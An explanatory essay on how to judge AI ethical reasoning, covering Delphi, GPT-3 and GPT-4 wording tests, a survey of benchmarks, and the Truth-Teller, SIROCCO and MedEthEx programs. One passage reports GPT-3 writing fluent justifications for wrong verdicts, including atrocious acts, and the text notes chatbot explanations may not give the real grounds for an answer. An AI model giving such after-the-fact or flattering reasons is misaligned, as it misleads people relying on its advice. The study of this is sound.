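# Whether AI systems can give good ethical reasons, and how to judge them against expert reasoning

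## What is an ethical reason, and why is a right answer not enough?

Ethical reasoning means deciding what someone ought to do and explaining why. Computer scientists have written programs to do parts of this since at least the 1990s, and millions of people now turn to chatbots when they have a decision to make. Most tests of these systems compare their answers with people's answers, for example by checking whether they label the same acts wrong. A program can pass such a test while giving poor reasons or none, which leaves a person who wanted advice with little to go on except the program's record.

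A short case from *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) helps introduce the terms. Rick has found out that his father is having an affair, and his mother does not know. Should he tell her?

The verdict is the conclusion that Rick should or should not tell his mother. An ethical reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. One reason to tell her is that she is making decisions about her own life based on a false belief, and one reason not to is that the news will hurt her. Each reason depends on facts of the case, and a fact that gives rise to a reason or changes its strength is a morally relevant feature. His mother's ignorance is a morally relevant feature, unlike the make of his father's car.

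A principle is more general. "Do not deceive people who trust you" applies to Rick's family and to many other cases. Philosophers dispute whether every reason is a principle applied to a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites Jonathan Dancy's work for powerful arguments that a moral truth need not have a principle behind it. On that view, an analysis of Rick's case could give good reasons without naming a principle.

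Rick's reasons conflict, so he has to weigh them by judging how strong each one is in his situation and saying why. The case for telling his mother is probably weaker if the affair ended ten years ago, but it is much stronger if she is about to put her savings into his father's business. He also has more than two options. As McLaren and Ashley point out, he could talk to his father first.

### Arguments without proofs

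McLaren and Ashley count practical ethics, along with law, among the "weak analytic domains", in which people must justify their decisions with arguments but cannot derive the correct answer by formal proof. For example, suppose that nobody should ever leave another person deceived about something central to her life. Rick's mother is deceived about her marriage, so Rick must tell her. This argument is valid, but few people would accept its first premise without exceptions. His mother might be dying, or might once have asked him never to bring her such news. Adding "usually" to the premise allows for these exceptions, but then the conclusion no longer follows. An equally valid argument, from the premise that children should stay out of their parents' marriage, leads to the opposite conclusion. Anyone deciding what Rick should do must therefore argue about which consideration is stronger in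 this family. One old way of doing so is casuistry, the comparison of a new case with clear or settled ones.

If nobody can prove the verdict, we have to judge the reasons for it, and two people can agree on the verdict while only one of them has a good reason. One friend advises Rick to tell his mother because of the savings she is about to hand over. Another gives the same advice because Rick's father humiliated him at Christmas and deserves it. Scoring only their verdicts would give both friends the same mark. The difference appears when the facts change. If Rick's father had behaved better at Christmas, the second friend would have told Rick to keep quiet, whether or not the savings were at stake.

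Careful people can also reason well and still disagree. Rick's two aunts might know all the same facts. One thinks he should tell his mother this week, because the longer he waits, the more of her life she spends deceived. The other thinks he should urge his father to confess and otherwise stay out of it, because a son who breaks such news may become estranged from both parents. They differ over how much a child's position between his parents should count, though neither has overlooked anything or made a logical error. Sometimes a disagreement like this disappears on closer examination, because one aunt has assumed that the mother suspects nothing and the other that she has known for years and would rather not discuss it.

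### Four questions about an answer

These possibilities leave four things to ask about any answer, whether it comes from an aunt or a machine:

- Is the verdict acceptable? It should fall within the range that reasonable people could defend. Several verdicts on Rick's case do. Blackmailing his father does not.
- Are the reasons good? They should be true of the case, count in the direction claimed and leave out nothing important. A knowledgeable reader can judge this from a single answer.
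- Do the reasons respond to the case? The analysis should change when a morally relevant feature changes, and should not change when only the wording or an idle detail does. To find out, a tester needs at least two versions of the case.
- Did the reasons produce the answer? An adviser may settle on a verdict and look for respectable reasons afterwards. The text will seldom give this away, so a tester has to examine the process that led to it.

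An answer can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose a chatbot tells Rick to weigh his mother's claim to honesty against the pain the truth would cause her, and to consider speaking to his father first. The verdict is sensible and the reasons are sound. But if Rick adds that his mother found the letters last month and the chatbot gives him the same paragraph again, its reasons had little to do with his family. Even if the chatbot correctly adjusts its analysis to every new fact, its verdict may come from something the analysis leaves out, such as a guess at what Rick would like to hear.

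### Delphi, and agreement as a test

The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, released a system called Delphi on 14 October 2021, as a paper and a public web demo. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) recounts that social media users began posting its outputs almost at once. The demo later received more than four million queries. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns only a verdict, either a yes or no or a phrase such as "it's rude".

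Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built Delphi by taking a language model already trained on common-sense questions and training it further on their Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The judgments came from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. On situations held back from training, Delphi's verdict matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The gap is partly because GPT-3 had no training on the Norm Bank. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 scored 82.8% when its prompt contained examples.

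Delphi's verdicts did change with context. It returned "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" again for killing a bear to please a child. A person who gave those three answers would presumably think that a child's life can justify the killing and a child's pleasure cannot, but Delphi doesn't state that reason, so the reader has to supply it. The reason is harder to guess for stranger pairs. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports one in which "becoming a robot" is bad and "becoming a cyborg" is acceptable. The verdicts alone can't show whether they reflect a distinction worth drawing, perhaps that a cyborg keeps some of its human body, or only that the two words appeared in different contexts in the training data.

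*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply by Talat and colleagues, argues that nobody could reasonably expect a model like Delphi to do more than mimic the people who supplied its data. Jiang and colleagues concede much of this. They present Delphi as a predictor of people's moral judgments, do not vouch that those judgments are correct, and report that the crowdworkers were mainly educated, white and American, with shared prejudices that the model can absorb. The 92.8% therefore measures agreement with those crowdworkers, and it is evidence of acceptable verdicts only to the extent that their own judgments were acceptable.

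### High scores and flipped verdicts

Agreement could still be good evidence of something deeper if it held up when the wording changed. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, tested this with GPT-3. Their test items came from ETHICS, a dataset also included in the Norm Bank. Each item was a short first-person description, usually one sentence long, labelled "wrong" or "not wrong". For each one, they gave GPT-3 labelled examples that shared words with it. GPT-3 reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the crowdworkers they recruited.

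Then they reworded items by hand, and most of the changes took minutes to invent. GPT-3's verdict on robbing an old man changed to "not wrong" when the robber "unburdened" him by helping him take out his wallet and moving its contents into his own hands. Its verdict on pouring hot coffee into a cup changed to "wrong" when the speaker "dumped the burning hot coffee."

A rewording may change the morality of the act as well as its description, in which case a new verdict would be correct. To check this, Albrecht and colleagues collected ten more human ratings for each version and asked how much the morally relevant details had changed, on a scale from 1 (least) to 5 (most). For 23 of the 30 rewordings that caused errors, the median was 1 or 2. Some of the other seven are poor evidence of a failure by GPT-3. When adopting a cat from a shelter was reworded as wanting the cat and so taking it,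 only a fifth of the raters still called the act "not wrong", so GPT-3's change of verdict looks right. Albrecht and colleagues were also looking for failures, so their examples show that such changes of verdict were easy to find in GPT-3, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

Albrecht and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to explain their answers. In 44.2% of the cases where a worker disagreed with the label, the worker had made a different assumption about the situation. One worker marked tossing a mother's book onto a bed as wrong, explaining that people should treat others' belongings with respect. Another marked giving a baby a rattlesnake to play with as "not wrong" but then wrote that it was criminal. An accuracy score counts both answers as errors, but the explanations show that the first came from a defensible reading of a sparse description, while the second was apparently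 a misclick. More than half of GPT-3's errors, by contrast, were on items where no human had disagreed with the label, such as one about packing a dog into a suitcase.

In preliminary experiments, asking GPT-3 for its reasons did not improve its accuracy, and the reasons often included facts that were not in the description. When the researchers supplied a wrong verdict and then asked for the reasoning, GPT-3 produced justifications for it, including for atrocious acts. It could therefore produce a fluent justification for almost any verdict, although this does not show that its reasons always came after its verdicts.

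GPT-3 is now several generations old. In a follow-up, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-4 on the reworded items, and it got most of them right. It still accepted an item about moving a pen one inch to the right of the bridge of someone's nose, which would put the pen in the person's eye. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from better reasoning, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) or something else. Later models have still been sensitive to wording. MINT Lab's overview of the research, *Language Model Moral Competence*, cites a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues in which leading models gave consistent answers only 60–80% of the time across different formulations of the same dilemma.

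### What the field has measured

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers, published from 2020 to 2025, that tested the moral competence of language models, meaning chiefly their grasp of moral concepts and reasons. They classified each paper by its datasets (the cases it used), the behaviours it elicited from the models and the metrics it applied. All but one of the papers elicited verdicts. Their counts are sorted below under the four questions, and one paper can fall in several rows.

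| Question | What the 69 papers did |
|---|---|
| Is the verdict acceptable? | 52 compared it with a reference answer; 10 asked whether it lay within reasonable bounds |
| Are the reasons good? | 33 asked for justifications; 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning |
| Do the reasons respond to the case? | 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent; 23 tested how models weighed morally relevant features |
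| Did the reasons produce the answer? | None |

The counts in the middle rows overstate how well the field has studied these questions. A model can give consistent verdicts while its reasons never change, and some of the 23 papers only inferred a model's grasp of the relevant features from how its verdicts changed. Many of the papers that judged reasoning quality checked little beyond contradictions and invented facts, or relied on readers' subjective impressions. The figure of 10 also needs caution, because Snoswell and colleagues elsewhere call the question of reasonable bounds "still untouched".

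Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral problems, so there is no correct label for a model to match. Pooling many people's verdicts does not create one, because different pooling methods give different results and the pooled verdicts may contradict each other. They therefore argue for testing the quality of a model's reasoning. People in a plural society expect one another to be reasonable, which Snoswell and colleagues take to mean reaching verdicts within an acceptable range, justifying them adequately, treating similar cases alike and making only reasonable mistakes. They stress justification because it lets others predict what an agent will do next, and because giving reasons shows respect to people who disagree. Both benefits depend on the agent's stated reasons being its real ones.

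Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, where a correct answer does exist. No reasonable person defends giving a baby a rattlesnake, so a model that approves of it has failed, whatever reasons it gives. Agreement with people is a fair test for such cases, but hardly anyone needs advice on them. For a case like Rick's, they propose breaking the justification into steps (finding the relevant features, connecting them with reasons, drawing a sensible conclusion) and comparing the model with human experts at each step.

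## How did the Truth-Teller program compare cases, and how did ethicists grade it?

McLaren and Ashley, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, built Truth-Teller, a program that takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and prints a short text on how they are alike and how they differ. In 1995 they had five ethicists mark these texts out of ten.

The idea came from casuistry. A casuist advising Rick would think of one family in which a son should clearly speak up and another in which he should clearly keep quiet, then ask which of the two Rick's family resembles more. Moral theologians used this method in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but "casuistry" later became an insult meaning clever, unsound argument. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore the method's reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and the method gained followers among medical ethicists,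 who have to advise on actual patients. Tremblay's *The New Casuistry* begins with a warning from the philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts that a theorist who moves away from the problems people actually face is talking about something he has invented. That warning explains some of the method's appeal.

Casuists call a case with a clear answer a paradigm case. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991), Jonsen uses "taxonomy" for placing a new case in a series of similar ones, so that its similarities to the paradigm and differences from it guide the judgment. He uses "kinetics" for the way one case can change how people see others, as when new circumstances turn a marginal case into a paradigm. Suppose a son learns that his father's affair has exposed his mother to a dangerous infection. People who had only discussed family secrets in terms of hurt feelings might find this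 case strange at first, but its answer is clear enough that they could then use it to judge other cases.

### Strong's five steps

Carson Strong, an American medical ethicist, set out a more explicit procedure in 1988. McLaren and Ashley summarise it in five steps, which are applied here to Rick:

1. Identify the "middle-level" principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation. A middle-level principle is more specific than a whole ethical theory and more general than a verdict on one case. Rick might list honesty, the avoidance of harm, and a son's loyalty to each parent.
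2. Identify the possible courses of action. Rick can tell his mother, keep quiet, or speak to his father first.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ from one another, which Strong calls factors. Comparing similar cases helps to find them. In Rick's case they include whether the affair is over and whether his mother is about to make a decision that depends on her marriage.
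4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or imagined, in which that option would be justified, and name the principle that justifies it. The paradigm for telling might be a mother who is about to sign her house over to a husband who plans to leave her. The paradigm for silence might be a dying mother and an affair that ended decades ago.
5. Compare the case with the paradigms and decide which it is closest to, judging by the factors present.

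Critics of casuistry object that choosing a different paradigm leads to a different conclusion. The fourth step reduces this danger by requiring a paradigm for every option, so Rick can't get the answer he wants by thinking of one convincing family. He still needs judgment for the fifth step. His case might share three factors with the paradigm for telling and two with the paradigm for silence, but counting them would be a poor way to decide, because one factor may matter more than all the others combined.

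McLaren and Ashley hoped eventually to build a program that followed a method like Strong's. Truth-Teller was a start, but it makes only the kind of comparison required by the fifth step of that method. It doesn't look for paradigms, decide which of two cases a problem is closer to, or give a verdict. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes both Truth-Teller and McLaren's later program SIROCCO as avoiding moral judgments and offering users relevant information instead.

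### What the programmers supplied

Truth-Teller can't read stories, so it works only from a version of each case that someone has translated into symbols. This version lists the people involved: the truth teller, who faces the decision; the truth receiver, who would hear the truth; and anyone else the decision affects. It also records the relationships between them, the actions open to the truth teller, and the reasons for each action. Telling the truth is always one of the actions, and some form of not telling it, such as lying or keeping silent, is another. A few cases also have an alternative, like Rick's talk with his father.

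The program uses two hierarchies to recognise when differently worded items are of the same kind. One groups about 80 relationships, including those between relatives, acquaintances, and buyers and sellers, under more abstract types such as high-trust and authority relationships. The other groups all the program's other reasons under four general ones: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these four on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*.

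Each reason also has a criticality, which is how serious the consequences are. A reason is altruistic if it concerns someone other than the truth teller, and principled if an ethical principle supports it. For example, a lawyer's reason to disclose his inexperience is principled because the programmers linked it to a principle that professionals should disclose inexperience when someone is depending on them.

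This structure reflects many ethical opinions. McLaren and Ashley placed a client's right to learn of a lawyer's inexperience under fairness. Another ethicist might have put it under avoiding harm, since the main danger is that an inexperienced lawyer will make a mistake that harms the client. The program would then have matched it with different reasons in other cases and printed a different comparison, even though the facts were the same.

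### Victor and Terry

McLaren and Ashley explain the program through a comparison of two people. Victor is a young lawyer with his own business, and a client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled. Should he tell the client? Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. Should Terry ignore this? The programmers gave the two cases the following reasons:

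| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| For telling the truth | The client's right to information about what he is buying; the client's right to know of Victor's inexperience; avoiding an unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting an example of honesty for the children; fairness to the other teams under the rules of the game |
| For keeping silent | Victor's financial gain; Victor's professional status | A competitive advantage for Terry, Sammie and the team; sparing Sammie distress |

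In the alignment phase, the program matches the parts of one case with the parts of the other. Both cases include telling the truth, so those actions match. Victor's two disclosure reasons and Terry's reason to uphold the rules have different names, but all three fall under fairness, so the program links them as an abstract match. Terry's reason to set an example for the children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

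In the qualification phase, the program assesses how strong the reasons are, first labeling each one by itself. It rates Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience high on trust and duty because a client relies on a professional adviser. It also labels the reason principled and altruistic, and rates its criticality average because the story mentions no critical consequences. Terry's reason to uphold the rules gets the same labels, except that trust and duty are average because coaches don't normally owe opposing players what lawyers owe their clients.

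Then the program compares the matched reasons. McLaren and Ashley give the rule in a footnote. A reason X is stronger than a reason Y if either of these holds:

- X has higher criticality than Y.
- X is stronger than Y on at least one of four qualifiers (trust, duty, altruism and being principled) and weaker on none of them.

Victor's reason involves more trust and duty and is not weaker on any other qualifier, so the program marks fairness as stronger in his case. The rule needs no numbers and allows no trade-offs between qualifiers. If two reasons are equally critical, but one involves more trust and the other is more altruistic, neither counts as stronger. This is cautious, since careful people could disagree about such a comparison. Read literally, the rule could make each of two reasons stronger than the other, one because of its criticality and the other because of trust. McLaren and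 Ashley presumably meant the four qualifiers to decide only when criticality is equal.

The rule covers only part of what weighing reasons requires. The program uses it to compare Victor's fairness reason with Terry's and determine in which case fairness has more force. But Victor must decide whether his client's right to know outweighs the fee he might lose, and the program never compares those two reasons.

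In the marshaling phase, the program selects what to put into the text. It begins by assigning the pair of cases to one of five comparison contexts:

- The dilemmas are comparable because the cases share reasons, identical or abstract, both for telling the truth and for not telling it.
- The dilemmas are comparable because the possible consequences of both are critical.
- Only some reasons are comparable: the cases share reasons for telling the truth or for not telling it, but not for both.
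- The dilemmas are incomparable because the cases have no similar reasons for similar actions.
- The dilemmas are incomparable because the possible consequences are much more critical in one case than in the other.

Victor and Terry both have fairness as a reason to speak, and both would benefit in some way from silence, so their cases belong to the context in which the two cases share reasons for and against telling the truth. For this context, the program presents the similarities first, then collects material for arguing that Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth and for arguing that Terry does. Fairness appears in the resulting text both as a similarity, because both cases involve it, and as a difference, because the program rated it stronger for Victor in the qualification phase.

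The interpretation phase turns the selected material into English using an augmented transition network, a kind of graph in which each route produces a sequence of sentences. Each comparison context has its own part of the graph. A reader with access to the coded cases could trace the comparisons in the text back to particular reasons and labels. The text therefore gives the program's actual grounds for saying that a reason is stronger in one case, whereas a chatbot's explanation may not give the actual grounds for its answer.

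### What the comparison includes and leaves out

After listing the similarities, the text argues for Victor that fairness is stronger in his case because of the trust and duty between him and his client. It gives four arguments for Terry. First, Terry could set an example of honesty for children. Second, the benefit of silence is weaker because the team's competitive advantage is probably small. Third, Terry's motives for telling the truth are all principled, whereas Victor also hopes to win goodwill. Fourth, Terry's motives are altruistic, whereas one of Victor's is selfish.

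The point about the children is good, because the players would learn something about rules from Terry's silence if they ever found out, and Victor's case has nothing like it. The claim about competitive advantage is more doubtful, because Sammie is the star player. It is reasonable only if it means that winning a children's league matters less than a lawyer's livelihood.

Strangely, the program's arguments about motives count one of Victor's reasons for telling the truth against him. He hopes to gain goodwill, and the program treats this as weakening his case relative to Terry's because it is unprincipled. If the programmers had deleted this reason, Victor's remaining reasons for honesty would all have been principled and altruistic, and Terry would have lost both advantages. But Victor owes his client the same disclosure whether or not he expects to profit from it. A selfish motive may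 affect how much credit he deserves for being honest, which is a separate question from whether he should be honest.

The finished text omits two of the reasons in the table: the future harm to Victor's client and Sammie's distress. Both would have helped the argument for Victor, since the harm gives him another reason to speak and the distress gives Terry a reason to stay silent. Omitting the client's harm is more serious, because anyone hiring a lawyer for a complex transaction would want to know what could go wrong. The programmers had coded this reason, so the program left it out when selecting what to present. A reader who saw only the finished text could easily think the case for Victor's honesty rested on fairness alone.

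### Victor and Josh

The program's output changes when the second case is Josh's. Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer at large. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives, and the third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour. He asks Josh where she lives.

Judy's life is at stake, while Victor's client faces nothing so serious, so the program assigns the pair to the context in which a difference in criticality makes the dilemmas incomparable. The text begins with this difference, then gives Josh's two reasons for not telling the truth, which are the danger to Judy's life and the distress a murder would cause her family. It describes Victor's reasons as far less critical and lists all six, including the future harm to his client, which was missing from the comparison with Terry. The text gives no opposing arguments about which man has the stronger basis for telling the truth.

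McLaren and Ashley offer the two texts as evidence that the program is sensitive to context. Victor's case was coded identically in both, but the program concentrated on shared reasons in one text and on the difference in stakes in the other. This is an improvement on a fixed template, which would have matched Josh's reasons with Victor's one by one and given the murder no special weight.

A casuist could have learned more from comparing the two cases, though. Strong's method uses clear cases as paradigms, and Josh's is one, since almost everyone agrees that he should not give the address. His silence is justified because the truth would help a murderer find his victim. Victor's client is planning no crime and needs the truth to protect himself, so Victor can't defend his own silence by pointing to cases like Josh's. The program's text includes the difference in stakes, which could partly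 support this argument, but presents it as a reason why the dilemmas are hard to compare.

### The ethicists' grades

McLaren and Ashley called their test a formative evaluation, meaning one meant to improve something still under development. They wanted to know whether the program's texts were at least "within range" of what people would write. For the first experiment, they had the program compare 20 randomly selected pairs of cases and added two comparisons by human writers, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. They told the five ethicists that people had written some of the texts and a program the others, but not which or how many.

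The ethicists graded every text from 1 to 10 on reasonableness, completeness and context sensitivity. For reasonableness, 10 meant "very reasonable, sophisticated" and 1 meant "totally unreasonable, wrong-headed". For completeness, 10 meant "comprehensive and deep" and 1 meant "totally inadequate and shallow". For context sensitivity, 10 meant "very sensitive to context, perceptive" and 1 meant "very insensitive to context".

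In the second experiment, the ethicists read five more program texts, each comparing Victor with a different person. Terry and Josh were two of the five. This time the ethicists gave one grade on each scale to the whole set. The average grades were as follows:

| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts on random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
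| 5 program texts on Victor, as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program was "somewhat successful" and that its comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's. They reported that one human text had the highest average on all three scales, with 9.0 for reasonableness and 8.8 for each of the others. Given the averages in the table, the other human text must therefore have received 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two program texts scored higher than it on every scale.

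In written comments, several ethicists complained that the program treated its assumptions as fixed and included no "what if" questions in its comparisons. An adviser discussing Victor's problem might ask whether it would matter if the client already knew that Victor was new to the work, or if an experienced colleague had agreed to check the documents. Such questions help establish which facts the advice depends on. McLaren and Ashley replied that to handle such questions, the program would need a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and people. They were considering a method that modified cases factor by factor, similar to one Ashley had used in earlier work on legal argument.

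Several evaluators also doubted the abstract matches. One questioned why the program had matched professional status with financial gain as two ways of "producing benefit". The match is correct but uninformative, because almost anything a person might want from keeping quiet is a benefit. McLaren and Ashley suggested that the hierarchy might need a more specific category, such as selfish benefits from a job. They also considered that people may usually look for exact matches when thinking about dilemmas, in which case the program would need a way to tell when an abstract match was worth mentioning.

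### How much the grades can show

The comparison with people uses only two human-written texts, and one of them accounts for most of the gap. The better text beat the program's average by 2.7 points on reasonableness, and the weaker one beat it by 1.1. On completeness, the weaker text was only 0.4 points ahead. With two other writers, the human average could easily have been close to the program's or much further above it. The human writers also did not compare the same pairs of cases as the program, so some of the difference may be due to easier or richer material. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both problems and say that a larger comparison on the same cases would have been premature.

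The absolute grades are hard to interpret because of the grading instructions. McLaren and Ashley asked the ethicists to mark the texts as they would mark short answers by college undergraduates, and to ignore awkward wording unless it badly affected the substance. On that standard, a 6.3 describes a passable student answer, short of the analysis an ethicist would write for a colleague. The human texts were marked the same way, so the low standard doesn't explain the program's lower scores. It may even have hidden part of the difference, since a text that already averages 9.0 has little room to score higher.

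The ethicists also probably worked out which texts the program had written. Its sentences repeat a few patterns, such as "Victor has the reason to", which an ethicist could probably recognise after reading several of the texts. Some may then have marked the program down for being a program, while others may have been impressed that a machine could do this at all. The grades do not show which effect was larger.

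Two of the five graders seem to have had ties to the project. McLaren and Ashley thank five people for taking part in the evaluation, presumably the five ethicists. One is Carson Strong, whose method inspired the program. He may have graded it generously for that reason, or unusually strictly because he knew how much of the method was missing. Another is Matt Keefer, apparently the Matthew Keefer who co-wrote *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction* with Ashley a year later (Ashley and Keefer, 1996). That paper reported preliminary results on how people reason about ethics and learn from cases. Neither connection shows that a grade was biased, but with only five graders, two people's marks make up 40% of every average.

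McLaren and Ashley attribute the higher grades in the second experiment at least partly to the ethicists' better understanding of the program's task. Someone who sees Victor compared with Terry in one text and with Josh in the next can notice that the program has changed its approach, which a single text cannot show. But the grades may also have risen because the ethicists had more practice by then, and because they were grading a set, in which a strong comparison may make up for a weak one. The experiment included no set by a human writer, so the program's 7.0 for context sensitivity cannot be compared with a human score.

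The five comparisons also test only whether the analysis responded to changes in the other person's case, because Victor's circumstances were the same in all of them. To test whether it responded to Victor's own situation, McLaren and Ashley would have had to change a fact about it, for instance by having the client say that he knew about Victor's inexperience and didn't mind. The program would probably have passed this test if someone had recoded the case correctly, by removing the client's unmet right to be told. It would have failed if the coder had overlooked the client's remark, because the coded case was its only source of information about the story.

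This dependence on the coding is the main problem with using the grades to measure the program's ethical reasoning. To write a perceptive comparison of Victor and Terry, a person must notice that children are watching Terry and that a client who hires an inexperienced lawyer may come to harm. The programmers noticed both and entered them as reasons. They also decided that lawyers owe clients more than coaches owe opposing teams, and they chose which reasons count as principled. The program itself found that Victor's case contained nothing like Terry's example to the children, worked out that fairness was stronger for Victor, and chose an order for presenting these points. These steps are part of ethical analysis, and they went beyond retrieving stored answers, since McLaren and Ashley picked the pairs for the first experiment at random. But when an ethicist graded a text highly for being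 "perceptive", the programmers deserved some of the credit.

The same problem makes the comparison with the human writers less equal than it looks. The graduate student and the law professor presumably had to find the reasons in the stories, while the program received them already coded. To address this, McLaren and Ashley could have given the writers the coded reasons too, or asked people outside the project to code the cases and checked how much the program's texts changed from one coder to another. The more its comparisons of Victor and Terry differed between careful coders, the more the grades would have reflected the coding rather than the program.

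## Can a program draw its reasons from precedents or from experts' judgments?

Truth-Teller's programmers supplied its reasons themselves, so its comparisons were only as good as their coding. A program might instead draw its reasons from experts. It can search decisions that an ethics board has explained and offer them as precedents. It can also learn a rule from cases on which ethicists agree, then apply it to cases they have not discussed.

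### Past decisions as definitions

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, has a Board of Ethical Review that interprets its code of ethics. According to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published* (2021), the society set up the board in 1954 because engineers kept asking how the code applied to specific circumstances. The board published its first case in 1958, about questionable conduct on a hydroelectric project financed by the World Bank. The catalogue had grown to nearly 650 cases by the fall of 2021.

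The engineers had to ask because the code's principles are so general. One requires them to hold public safety paramount, which doesn't settle whether an engineer may sign drawings she has only skimmed. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles intensionally, meaning precisely enough to deduce an answer from the facts. An extensional definition lists instances instead. When experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to specific facts of the case, and each link adds an instance. If the board has applied the safety principle to an engineer who signed unchecked drawings, and to another who kept quiet about a cracked beam at his client's request, the principle now covers both kinds of conduct, although neither appears in its wording. An engineer with a new problem can then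 check whether it resembles either case.

McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, searches for past cases similar to a new one and uses the links between principles and facts in those cases to suggest which principles and precedents are relevant to the new case. As with Truth-Teller, someone first has to translate the new case into symbols, and the program gives no verdict. McLaren and Ashley (1999) describe a web tool meant to keep these translations consistent, and an experiment on how much small changes in a case's description affected the first phase of retrieval.

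McLaren tested how well SIROCCO predicted the principles and past cases relevant to a new case, using the board's own analyses as the standard. SIROCCO did better than both a version of itself without the links and a program that searched the full text of the cases. The comparison with the version without links is more informative, because only the links can explain the difference in performance. The text search also lacked the coding, in which a person had already picked out the important facts. If that person had read the board's opinion first, the coding might even have favoured the facts that the board discussed.

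A score of this kind treats the board's citations as complete. Suppose the board discusses an engineer's competence but overlooks that she showed a client's confidential plans to a friend. If a program suggested the principle on confidentiality, the score would count that as an error, even though the principle applies. Even a perfect list of principles and precedents leaves most of the reasoning to the engineer. She still has to work out why her skimmed drawings are like the cracked beam, and what to do if public safety and loyalty to her client conflict.

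### A rule learned from four patients

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, wanted a program that would resolve such conflicts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their first attempt, JEREMY, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It estimated how much pleasure and displeasure each action would bring to everyone affected, and chose the action with the highest net pleasure. They rejected the theory behind it because most ethicists think it can permit violations of people's rights, such as killing one person to save five.

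Anderson and colleagues drew on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross left it to intuition to decide which duty is stronger, and they objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. So they collected cases in which the duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer, and had a program find a rule that fits them all.

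The resulting program, MedEthEx, handles one dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 to +2 on each of three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if a factor such as false information or an irrational fear has compromised the patient's autonomy.

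In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection. Accepting his refusal scores −2 on harm, −2 on good and +2 on autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. Here the ethicists favour accepting, so the differences are −4, −4 and +3. MedEthEx learned from this case and three others:

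| What the patient refuses, and why | Ethicists' answer | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine to ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of untrue rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
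| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these, the program learned to prefer one option to the other if the differences in its favour meet any of four conditions:

1. Autonomy is at least +3.
2. Harm is at least −1, good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
3. Harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2.
4. Good is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

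A new patient might refuse the same antibiotic for the same infection, but only because he has heard a false rumour that the pills are contaminated. Trying again still scores +2, +2 and −1. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and now only +1, because the refusal is based on a mistake. The differences in favour of trying again are +4, +4 and −2, which meet the third and fourth conditions. Those in favour of accepting, −4, −4 and +2, meet none. MedEthEx therefore recommends trying again, although the medical facts are the same as in the religious patient's case.

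Under the learned rule, the health worker should accept any fully autonomous refusal. If the refusal is not fully autonomous, she should try again when accepting it would allow preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in his quality of life. The dilemma has only 18 possible combinations of scores, and the rule learned from four of them gives an answer for all 18.

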